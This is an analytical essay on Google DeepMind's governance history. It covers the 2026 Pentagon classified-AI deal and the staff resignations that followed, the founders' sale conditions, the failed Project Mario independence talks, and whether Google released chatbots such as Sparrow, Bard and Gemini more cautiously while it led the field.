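In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Google signed a deal on 27 April allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract.

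Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises the deal's terms, which come from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. The Pentagon may use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Both sides agreed that the AI was not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, and that nobody should put it to either use. But Google got no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so if the report is right, it can object to a use but has little power to stop it.

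Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security. It said it still shared the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, and that it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard industry terms. The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company had "proudly" worked with defence departments and would continue to do so (Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*).

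On the day Google signed the contract, more than 600 of its employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse it. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and some worked at DeepMind. In 2018, a petition and threats to resign had led Google to leave Project Maven. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that workers no longer had that kind of power over the company.

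Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal that would have let Google supply AI for purposes such as logistics and missile defence, while requiring human control over each attack on people. A review body of seven senior employees would have advised on contracts. Google's leaders could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed it, and they could not have dissolved the body without notice. Turner wanted to make it harder for Google to drop a limit quietly, as he thought it had done with the 2018 principles.

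Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it, and they passed him on to more junior colleagues. These colleagues seemed enthusiastic but expected an answer to take months, and Google signed the Pentagon deal before Turner got one. He left on 9 June. Turner argued in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis and Dean could not honestly stay at Google without either explaining how the deal fitted their pledge or openly giving the pledge up.

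Their best reply is that selling a general-purpose model to an army is not the same as helping to build an autonomous weapon, especially when the contract discourages that use. Turner answers that Google has no way of knowing what the Pentagon does with the model. He believes it runs on isolated military servers that would send Google no record of the requests. If so, his objection also weakens the rule Hassabis described to Perrigo, because nobody can weigh the benefits and risks of a use they don't know about.

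Google can still refuse some military projects. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after getting through an early round. It cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Such a review can only stop projects whose purpose is clear from the start, so an agreement covering every lawful use gives reviewers nothing specific to reject.

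A few other employees have left since. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June in protest at the military contracts (Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google has not changed its position and states that its AI Principles, as revised in 2025, still guide its work (Google (2026)).

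### What the conditions reveal about the founders' wishes

The founders very probably cared about how people would use their technology. They made their demands in private, almost two years before OpenAI existed, when few people outside the field worried about AGI. A company that wanted an ethics board mainly for its reputation would have announced it, but the public learned of DeepMind's through a leak.

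The military condition is better evidence than the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement because it gave the founders no extra power or money and closed off a market for their buyer. It may have helped them recruit researchers who disliked military work, but that benefit seems too small to explain it. Founders who only wanted to keep running their own laboratory would also have liked the agreement, because it kept the laboratory's most valuable invention away from Google, particularly if they sat on the board that controlled that invention.

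The conditions governed who would control the technology and what they could do with it. No known term limited how much computing DeepMind could use, required safety tests before it trained a larger system, or gave anyone the right to stop its research. Neither condition is good evidence that the founders wanted to go slowly, because founders in a hurry to build AGI might have asked for the same things. The sale also gave DeepMind the money and chips to work faster.

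The lack of any publicly known term about pace does not prove much either, because the contract is secret. Suppose, using invented figures, that founders who wanted a slower path had a 30% chance of asking for such a term, and the public had a 50% chance of hearing about it by now. There would then be a 15% chance that outsiders would know of the term and an 85% chance that they would not. If founders who wanted to hurry would never have asked for one, the likelihood ratio is 0.85, which shifts the odds only slightly against a wish to go slowly.

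One part of the deal, a board that would control AGI, could have made a slow final stage possible. The board could have kept AGI in the laboratory for years while scientists studied it, much as Hassabis proposed on DeepMind's podcast in 2022. It could also have refused to let DeepMind use AGI to build a stronger system. But the board would have received this power only after AGI existed, so it could have delayed AGI's use and the development of later systems, but not AGI's arrival.

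### What the founders could have enforced

The conditions were much weaker as limits on Google. The military ban did not last, although its wording was clear. It is unclear whether Google overruled Hassabis. He defended the new policy in public and put his name to the announcement, so he may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted a decision he could not prevent and made the best case for it. If he did agree with the change, it is still unknown whether he could have held Google to the ban against its will.

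The Review Agreement may not have been legally enforceable against Google, because the other party to it was DeepMind, which Google owned once the sale was complete. A company that owns all of another company's shares can normally replace its directors, and the directors decide whether it goes to court. The barristers may have foreseen this and given the founders or the board members a personal right to sue. If they did not, Google could in effect have released itself from its promise.

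The founders' practical power came from elsewhere. Hodson counted the loyalty of Hassabis's staff as one source, because Google would rather they worked for him than moved to Facebook or Apple. Good publicity also helped. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and depended on Alphabet to cover the loss. Threatening to resign is a clumsy way to enforce a contract, because it works only if the other side believes the threat, and carrying it out means losing any further influence. For Hassabis, resigning would also have meant leaving the laboratory he had built to reach AGI.

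Keeping the conditions also meant giving up more as time went on. In 2014 DeepMind was teaching programs to play Atari games, and Google gave up very little by promising not to let armies use them. After merging with Google Brain in 2023, DeepMind developed Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products. The same promise would then have kept Google's best AI out of all military and intelligence work. If DeepMind had led the field alone, it would also have faced pressure to drop the promise, because its technology would have been at least as valuable to its owner.

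Competition partly explains why the ban was dropped. Hassabis argued in part that other companies' models were available anyway, an argument a single leader could not have made. If that leader had refused to supply an army, the army would have had to do without. But a government with only one possible supplier would also have had more reason to force that supplier to cooperate. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing even though OpenAI and Musk's company xAI were willing to take its place.

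The founders seem to have doubted that the sale conditions were enough. In 2015, little more than a year after the sale, they began asking Google for independence. They later asked for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members.

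## Would an independent DeepMind have moved more slowly?

In August 2015 Google's founders put the company under a new parent, Alphabet, which also owned smaller businesses in fields such as health research and broadband. Larry Page ran Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai took over Google. DeepMind could now leave Google and become another Alphabet company. Hassabis would then have answered to Page. Hodson describes Page as a sympathiser who once said he had built Google to found an AI company.

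The negotiations, known inside DeepMind as Project Mario, went on in one form or another until 2021. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account of them. If the founders had succeeded, they might have gained the power to move slowly that the sale conditions had not given them, but they might not have used it that way.

### Six years of talks

The early plan was a spin-out inside Alphabet, governed by this evenly split, nine-member "3-3-3" board. By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a short outline of a deal's main points written before the binding contract. Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's products, which was reasonable from his position. Google could spare a broadband business, but it was starting to build machine learning into search, translation and its phones, and the spin-out would have meant giving up control of its best-known AI researchers.

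According to Mallaby, the founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors and donors, and Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's funders, pledged $1 billion. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* adds that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Hoffman together, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go.

In June 2017 the founders told their staff that DeepMind would become a "global interest company", an independent laboratory without shareholders and bound by a charter, although Google had not finally agreed to this. By 2018 the two sides were discussing a deal in which Google would pay DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. Those talks also failed. At the end of 2019 Page stepped down and Pichai became head of Alphabet as well as Google, so the executive who had objected to the spin-out now had the final say over it.

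DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that talks with Google about gaining more independence were over. Parmy Olson broke the story in the Wall Street Journal the following month, and The Verge summarised it in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google replied that a non-profit structure made no sense after all the money it had put in. Google's existing Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind said in a statement that it had explored various structures over the years and was proud to have "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

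### How a 3-3-3 board would have voted

The three independent members would have decided a vote only when DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed. A majority of the nine-member board would have been five votes, so if each company's three members had voted together and on opposite sides, either side would have needed two of the three independents to win.

Suppose DeepMind wants to hold back a new system for a year of testing and Alphabet wants to launch it. Suppose also that each independent member has a 70% chance of siding with DeepMind, an invented figure, and decides separately from the others. The chance that at least two of them do so is:

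3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

DeepMind would get its delay nearly four times out of five, or half the time if the independents were equally likely to vote either way. Both odds are much better than those of a wholly owned subsidiary, which gets a delay only if its owner agrees. The result depends heavily on who chooses the independents. If Alphabet could fill two of the three independent seats with people who shared its views, it would win all of these votes.

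A 3-3-3 board could have stopped Google from hurrying DeepMind, but it could not have made DeepMind slow down against its leaders' wishes unless Alphabet also wanted to wait. If Hassabis's side had wanted to train a larger model quickly and Alphabet's side had agreed, they would have won by six votes to three even if every independent member had objected.

### A company without shareholders

The global interest company was a more radical idea because it removed the owner. It was to be a company limited by guarantee, a form commonly used by British charities and clubs. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the members of such a company promise to contribute a certain amount if it is wound up, typically £1 each according to Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee*. Like shareholders, they vote at general meetings and can usually appoint and remove the directors, but they have no stake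 they can sell.

Nobody could have bought such a company the way Google bought DeepMind. Its founding rules, the articles, could also have given outside bodies the right to appoint some directors, so a board like the 3-3-3 one would have been quite possible.

The law allows a guarantee company to distribute its profits, so the ban on dividends would have had to come from DeepMind's articles. Members can normally change the articles by a three-quarters vote. DeepMind's protection against a later reversal would therefore have depended on who its members were and whether its lawyers had made the key articles harder to amend. Independence would mostly have meant control by the founders if the three of them had been the only members, but not if the members had been twenty universities and charities.

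A charter would have changed the directors' duty. Directors of an ordinary company must promote its success for the benefit of its members, which in DeepMind's case means Google. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors of a company with some other purpose must pursue that purpose instead. A board with a charter to develop AI safely for humanity could have turned down a very profitable launch without breaching its duty. DeepMind's directors today would have to explain how turning it down was good for Google, perhaps because it protected Google's reputation.

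But the duty leaves directors a lot of discretion. Under the government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, they decide in good faith what the company's purposes are and how best to achieve them. A director who sincerely believed that AGI would soon cure cancer could argue that the charter required DeepMind to hurry, while another could argue that it required ten years of study. A court would be unlikely to choose between them.

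A charter slows a laboratory down only if it contains a term about pace, such as a rule against training a model above a certain size until the previous one has passed outside tests. OpenAI included a similar term in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. The publicly known plans for the global interest company contain no such term.

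The purpose in a company's charter also loses priority when the company runs out of money. According to the explanatory notes, insolvency displaces the directors' ordinary duty, and the law then requires them to consider creditors' interests. Most charities are unlikely to face this, but DeepMind owed more than £1 billion.

### Who would have paid?

DeepMind was far from supporting itself. Its accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, and most of its income came from its owner, Alphabet. Hodson reports that DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017, nearly all its revenue that year.

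| Year | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million |

The first two rows come from Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. Hodson gives a lower loss for 2017, £282 million, perhaps because one figure is before tax and the other after. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) gives the 2019 results and also reports that Google had waived a debt of £1.1 billion and agreed to keep funding DeepMind. The debt exceeded two years of losses. While it was outstanding, Google could have made repayment a condition of independence, and a charter would not have prevented this.

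The sums in Project Mario would not have lasted very long, even though they look enormous beside these losses. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* puts DeepMind's expenses at £568 million in 2018 and £717 million in 2019, a rise of 26%. At the exchange rate in Thomson's article, the 2019 figure is about $980 million. The table assumes that the money starts in January 2019, that Google pays its $15 billion in equal yearly amounts, and that DeepMind has no other income.

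| Funding | If costs stay at the 2019 level | If costs rise by 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion from outside, all at once | lasts about five years | runs out in 2022 |
| $15 billion from Google over ten years | lasts all ten years, with about $5 billion to spare | runs short in 2023 |

If its costs had kept rising, DeepMind would have been spending more than Google's $1.5 billion a year by 2021 and would have used up its savings by 2023. The assumed growth rate may be a little high, since DeepMind's actual expenses rose by an average of 18% a year from 2019, reaching £1,391 million in 2023. At that rate, the $15 billion deal would have run short in 2024 instead. But these expenses come from the accounts of only one British company within the group, and may not reflect what an outside company would have had to pay for Google's chips.

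Both estimates put the shortage at about the time language models became very expensive to train. An independent DeepMind would then have needed new money, and a guarantee company can't issue shares. It could have borrowed, but lenders would have wanted to know how it would repay them. It could have asked for donations, although very few people can give away a billion dollars, let alone every year. It could also have sold products or services.

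OpenAI faced this problem first. It began as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, found that it needed far more, and in 2019 set up a profit-making arm that took $1 billion from Microsoft. Within four years it had released ChatGPT. Its history shows that a lab can start out independent of shareholders and still come under commercial pressure later. This does not prove that DeepMind would have gone the same way, because OpenAI had different leaders and might have wanted products anyway.

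Google's money may even have protected DeepMind from some of that pressure. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that DeepMind felt no immediate need to rush decisions about making money, for instance through advertising. At the time, OpenAI was testing advertisements and expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Hassabis has an obvious interest in saying this, but the two companies' finances do differ.

### The case that independence would have meant a slower pace

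A DeepMind outside Google would have had no search business to protect. When ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders feared for their main source of income and reorganised their AI research around a competing product. Pichai could not have merged an independent DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 or set its researchers a launch date. Its directors could have chosen to continue protein research after ChatGPT's release.

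DeepMind's decision to keep Gopher private suggests that an independent DeepMind might have moved more slowly. Google was not asking for a chatbot at the time. A charter and independent directors would have given DeepMind's leaders the same freedom to hold models back after 2022, when Google did want a chatbot. The public might have waited longer for DeepMind's models, and outside directors would have had time to ask what tests each one had passed.

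Independent directors would also have changed what outsiders learned. Unlike the members of the 2014 ethics board, the directors of a British company have to register their names. They can see its papers and resign publicly if they object to what they find. A laboratory that has to persuade three well-informed independent directors of each major step will probably take slightly longer over it.

All this supports slower releases and more care over them much better than it supports a later date for AGI.

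### The case that it would have meant a faster one

Product work took time that DeepMind's researchers could have spent on AGI. They adapted their speech program WaveNet for Google's voice assistant, improved battery life on Android phones and cut the cost of cooling data centres. In 2019 DeepMind spent £717 million and billed the rest of Alphabet £266 million. If those bills roughly matched the cost of product work, it took up as much as 37% of spending. The share may be much lower, since Alphabet could have been paying generously to support research. An independent laboratory could have moved some of the people doing product work to AGI.

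The terms discussed in 2018 would also have given DeepMind $1.5 billion a year, roughly twice its expenses at the time. A ten-year promise would have let it hire people and reserve chips without arguing for its budget each year. Hodson reports that AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated", after Ruth Porat, the Alphabet finance chief who had already halted the expansion of Google's broadband business. Researchers who do not have to worry about such cuts can take on longer and riskier projects.

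DeepMind seems to have presented independence as a way to go faster. Mallaby sums up a presentation it gave in 2018 as a request to be empowered to sprint for AGI. The word "sprint" is his, and DeepMind may have put it more mildly, but he is unlikely to have summed up a presentation about taking more time that way.

The presentation was a request to Google for $15 billion, which limits what it tells us about the founders' intentions. People asking for that much money tend to promise results, and someone who privately hoped for a long, careful final stage would have had good reason not to say so. Suppose, using invented figures, that founders who wanted speed had an 80% chance of making such a pitch and founders who wanted a slower path had a 40% chance. The presentation would then double the odds that they wanted speed. Hassabis's 2022 remark on DeepMind's podcast about pausing before AGI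 is about equally strong evidence that they wanted a slower path.

The two can also both be sincere, if Hassabis wanted to hurry only until the final stage. A single leader that is well ahead can pause without being overtaken, and a board that Google does not control can let it. Independence would then have made the final, dangerous stage start earlier and last longer. AGI would have arrived later only if the pause was longer than the time saved before it.

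The negotiations themselves unintentionally affected DeepMind's pace by occupying Hassabis for years, including when the transformer appeared. If Google had agreed to the first term sheet in 2016, DeepMind's leaders would have had more attention for research when language models were starting to improve, though they might still have dismissed the models.

### What else the founders wanted

Control is the motive that fits every version of the plan. The founders asked for DeepMind to become an Alphabet company, then for outside money, then for a company with no owner. Each would have let them run the laboratory with less interference from Google. People might want that control to slow AI down, to build it first, or just to avoid having a boss. Hodson writes that Hassabis had tried to protect DeepMind's independence from the start and had always insisted that it stay in London.

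Money may have played a part in the early talks. A spun-out DeepMind could have given its staff shares that would have made them rich if the company did well. Alphabet shares reward them much less directly for DeepMind's success, because DeepMind is a small part of a very large business. Even if the founders did not want more wealth for themselves, this was a serious matter for a laboratory trying to keep researchers whom Facebook and Apple wanted to hire.

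The global interest company would have given that up. British law does not let a guarantee company have share capital, and the *Companies Act 2006* treats any division of the company into "shares or interests" as share capital, which rules out issuing stakes under another name. DeepMind could have paid high salaries and bonuses, but it could not have offered anyone a stake that might be worth a hundred times as much in ten years. Founders who mainly wanted to get rich would be unlikely to have proposed this form. It was less of a sacrifice for them than for most people, since they had already sold one company. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock from the sale was worth around £100 million, although Alphabet had reportedly delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment.

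DeepMind also had an internal trading team, which Mallaby says was meant to help fund independence. The idea made some sense because financial markets offer a clear measure of success and plenty of data, and a trading firm doesn't need customers or products. But trading profits depend on how much money a firm has to invest. DeepMind would have needed about £2.4 billion in capital to cover its 2019 loss with a 20% annual return, which few funds sustain for long.

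The trading team is poor evidence that the founders wanted to go slowly, and it is also hard to reconcile with their wish for fewer distractions. Talented programmers who study share prices are not working on AGI or its safety. The founders were apparently willing to give up some research to leave Google, which suggests they valued control for more than the extra speed it would bring.

Like the agreement they had reportedly made before the sale, their stated worry about a single company controlling AGI is about who holds it rather than when it arrives.

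If Project Mario had succeeded, DeepMind would probably have released its systems more slowly and done research faster, at least until money ran short. The funding matters more than the charter for the date of AGI. With $15 billion from Google in 2018, DeepMind could have paid to train large language models earlier than it did, if it had believed in them. By about 2023 it would have needed a new source of money, and a laboratory that refused to sell anything might have fallen far behind because it could not pay for chips.

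### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis has since come to see the talks as futile. According to Mallaby, he believes that safety is not about governance structures. If he is right, little was lost when Google refused, and the decisions that matter are made by the people who build the systems and have a say in how a company uses them.

Some good evidence supports him. The ethics board set up as part of the sale seems to have met once. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A board with full legal authority can still lose to people who can take the staff and the money elsewhere. DeepMind's 3-3-3 board would have had the same weakness. If the independent members had voted to stop a project that Hassabis and Google both wanted,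 the researchers could have continued it elsewhere.

He also has an obvious reason to decide that a structure would not have helped, because he tried to get one and failed. During the talks, he evidently thought structures mattered enough to justify three years of work with lawyers and bankers.

Critics answer that DeepMind's leaders can influence Google from the inside only as long as Google lets them. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of whom was on the founding team. All of the company's £1,325 million in revenue came from other parts of the group, which also employed its entire workforce, and Google had promised in writing to support it for at least another twelve months. The company made a profit of £174 million only because Google paid it more for its research than the research cost. The laboratory's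 influence over Google therefore rested on its leaders' personal standing, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026, a few months after Google's Pentagon agreement.

Engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) saw his move as part of a gradual shift of power to Google's Californian headquarters. One said reporting lines had been moving away from him for some time. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom. Even if Google is right, it could change its mind next year, and nothing in DeepMind's legal structure would prevent it, whereas a company limited by guarantee with its own members could have refused.

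Relying on one person is also a risk when that person's judgment is in dispute. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission, but added that this is typical of successful founders. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a hostile review of Mallaby's book, highlights Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could mislead his own staff. The reviewer doubts that AGI is coming at all and has little patience with anyone who says it is. Someone who disagrees about AGI and thinks well of Hassabis could still want another person to be able to tell him no.

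The strongest reply to his verdict is that the failed structures were weak. The ethics board had no known power over DeepMind's current work, and OpenAI's board depended on a company that investors and employees could abandon. Neither case is much evidence about the kind of board Google never let DeepMind try, one with its own money, a charter with specific limits and members who cannot sell out.

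Some of DeepMind's London staff are again seeking formal power. In May 2026 they began campaigning for a union, which Nolan calls the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. They had been unhappy since Google dropped its limits on weapons work in February 2025, and the Pentagon agreement prompted them to act. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, where the two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union should cover.

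## Did Google and DeepMind act more cautiously when they were ahead?

Google had chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but held them back even though no board or charter prevented their release. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google had opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public. Comparing Google's conduct before and after ChatGPT's launch is the closest thing to an experiment on whether Google and DeepMind were more cautious when they were ahead.

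Comparing Google's behavior before and after ChatGPT's launch gives only weak evidence that being ahead made it more cautious. The launch happened only once, and there was no similar company without a rival to compare Google with. Language models were also improving quickly, so Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway. Google also had selfish reasons to wait. Wrong answers could hurt its reputation, and a chatbot could draw people away from its search engine, where it sells advertisements.

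### Sparrow

In September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT, DeepMind presented a chatbot called Sparrow, which it had built from its Chinchilla language model. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, described how they trained it to be helpful while following 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings:

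1. Paid testers read part of a conversation and picked the best of several replies. A "preference model" learned to predict their choices.
2. In another task, testers received a single rule, tried to trick the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. A "rule model" learned to predict these judgments.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded Sparrow for replies that scored well with both models. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original Chinchilla, much as AlphaStar's training had kept it close to human play.
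4. To answer a user, Sparrow wrote eight possible replies, half of them based on a Google search, and gave the one with the best score. If that reply used a search result, Sparrow displayed the result as evidence.

Specific rules gave better training data than a general instruction to look for harmful statements. Testers agreed more about violations with specific rules (0.53) than with a general one (0.37), on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Specific rules also led testers to faults they would otherwise have missed, such as giving financial advice.

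| Measure | Chinchilla with written instructions only | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule when a tester tried to make it | roughly 24% | 8% |
| Answers rated entirely true | 44% | 63% |
| Testers who found it trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Bias on a test of gender stereotypes | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bias on questions without enough information to answer | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Training made Sparrow more accurate and harder to trick, but also more biased. On the gender test, the share of answers that fit a stereotype rose from 53% to 55% (a bias score of 0.06 to 0.10), where 50% would mean that answers fit stereotypes as often as they went against them. On the other test, the trained model became less willing to say that it didn't know. Training also failed to help with several rules, including those against insults and medical advice, partly because DeepMind had collected less data on these subjects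 to protect its testers from distressing conversations.

DeepMind never released its dialogue agent Sparrow. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presented it as a research model and proof of concept, and Glaese and her co-authors wrote that Sparrow's rules needed a lot more work before real-world use. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who helped lead the project, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had held Sparrow back because of its biases and other flaws, and said of commercial uses, "We're not close to there."

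The flaws would have mattered in a public product. Suppose a million people each ask Sparrow one factual question a day, and one in a thousand also tries to make it break a rule. At the measured rate, 80 of those 1,000 attempts would succeed. But the researchers rated only about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, so about 200,000 people would get an answer that was mostly or entirely false. That would have been a serious problem for a company that people rely on for correct information.

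Irving's explanation is fairly good evidence of care, because he gave it before ChatGPT came out, when DeepMind had no need to explain why it had fallen behind. But most research prototypes never become products, and DeepMind had no chatbot business, so it might not have released Sparrow anyway. In January 2023 Hassabis told TIME that Sparrow might enter a private beta, a trial for a limited group of users, later that year. The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* also reported the remark. A private trial is still cautious, but DeepMind had moved towards release within four months of presenting Sparrow, and ChatGPT is the obvious reason.

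### Google's reasons for holding back

Google's other researchers had chatbots too. Meena could hold a believable conversation by 2020, and LaMDA followed. Google said it had kept them out of its products mainly because of safety concerns, though The Decoder suspected it had other reasons too.

Google's leaders gave one of those other reasons in December 2022. At a staff meeting, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that LaMDA had been at Google for a while. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that wrong information carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up, so Google had to move more conservatively. CNBC reported the exchange, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* summarised it. According to Entrepreneur, Dean also said that Google very much wanted to put these models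 into real products.

James Manyika spoke more about the public that month, telling a conference that AI came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry (2022) reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*. Curry added that regulators might step in if companies were careless.

Concern for reputation and concern for users often lead to the same decision, since a false answer about medicine harms both. But concern for reputation protects users only from faults they notice and blame on the company. Users would quickly notice if a chatbot insulted them, but they would be much less likely to notice if it rarely mentioned women when asked about famous scientists. Glaese and her colleagues gave the latter as an example of a bias their rules could not catch.

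Google's search business gave it a reason to delay that was unrelated to safety, because a single written answer has less room for advertisements than a page of links. If this was Google's main reason for waiting, it would probably have kept waiting without competition from OpenAI, but it would have had little reason to use the extra time for testing.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a more favourable account. He had worked at Google for ten years before he left in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology (Fortune, 2023). In an interview with the Spectator, *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he said that Google had had chatbots for a long time and had behaved very responsibly by not releasing them. "But you can only do that when you're the leader," he said. He thought Google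 had no choice once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft. He told a conference the same week that in a capitalist system nobody could stop Google from competing with Microsoft, according to *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown).

Hinton knew what Google's researchers had built, and after leaving he no longer had to please an employer. But he told Lazarus that he left partly to make his praise of Google more credible, so he had clearly already decided to praise it. He was also a researcher and may not have known how executives weighed safety against advertising. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* followed his praise with a Bloomberg report from the month before, in which employees described ethical lapses in Google's rush to compete.

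While it was ahead, Google was slow to let the public use its language models, but it was training some of the largest in the world. It announced PaLM in April 2022, months before ChatGPT. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 540 billion × 780 billion), roughly eight times as much as GPT-3. Hinton told Lazarus that after PaLM explained why a joke was funny, he began to fear that AI might replace people.

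### The code red

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in late 2022 because they feared for the search business. The New York Times saw a presentation the following month that described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Development teams would also find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Sam Altman tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

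The presentation is the clearest evidence that Google lowered its standards because of a rival. Better models might explain why more products passed a review, but not why Google changed the review itself. Some of the old process may have been pointless delay that Google could remove without making its products less safe, but cutting paperwork would not have required Google to accept more risk.

Google's first advertisement for Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, and employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demonstration. In April, Pichai acknowledged in a television interview that Bard often hallucinated and said that nobody in the field had solved the problem. Google had added a button that let users check Bard's answers with an ordinary search (Murray, 2023).

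Better technology does little to explain Bard's release, because Bard first ran on a small version of LaMDA, a model Google had already held back. Sparrow had also invented facts. Different groups made the two decisions, DeepMind for Sparrow and Google's product managers for Bard. Still, within seven months Alphabet went from keeping such a chatbot in the laboratory to offering one to the public and working on its faults afterwards.

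Google also learned from ChatGPT how much people wanted a chatbot, a demand that Hassabis admits the leading laboratories had underestimated. If Google's executives had expected a public outcry over false answers, seeing millions of people happily use ChatGPT gave them good reason to think a release would harm Google's reputation less than they had feared. Google therefore probably changed its approach partly because of what it had learned. Without OpenAI, it would have had to learn this from its own trial, which it might not have run for years.

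### The merger and Gemini

After merging in April 2023, DeepMind and Google Brain worked together on Gemini. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis explained that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects. He was proud of "getting the shipping culture going", meaning taking calculated risks and releasing products fast, though he hoped Google was still thoughtful and rigorous about what it released. Google took a year to 18 months to reorganise its systems so that new models could quickly reach products such as Search, YouTube and Chrome.

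Hassabis had once wanted to keep AI in the laboratory, so this was a large change. A writer in the London Review of Books thought it significant that he had given up his autonomy in return for leading the combined group, and was pessimistic about the prospects for AI research that did not increase advertising revenue. Hassabis might answer that a laboratory has to compete to have any influence over how AI develops. But the shortage of chips would have arisen as models grew, even without OpenAI, so Google might eventually have merged the two groups anyway. ChatGPT probably determined when the merger happened and made products more urgent.

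Google was soon releasing models faster than it published safety reports on them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled as experimental, but took about three weeks to publish the model card with its test results. Critics complained that the card was short and contained little about dangerous abilities. Google published a fuller version at the end of April. The year before, at an international summit in Seoul, it had signed safety commitments that included being open about how it tested for severe risks. TIME reported in August that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking these commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

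The fuller report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed a warning level for hacking ability, which meant Google thought a version released within months might be dangerous. Google had therefore tested the model for such risks, and the report's lateness does not prove that the testing was careless. But people had been using the model for a month before they could read the result, during which no outsider could tell whether Google had run the tests.

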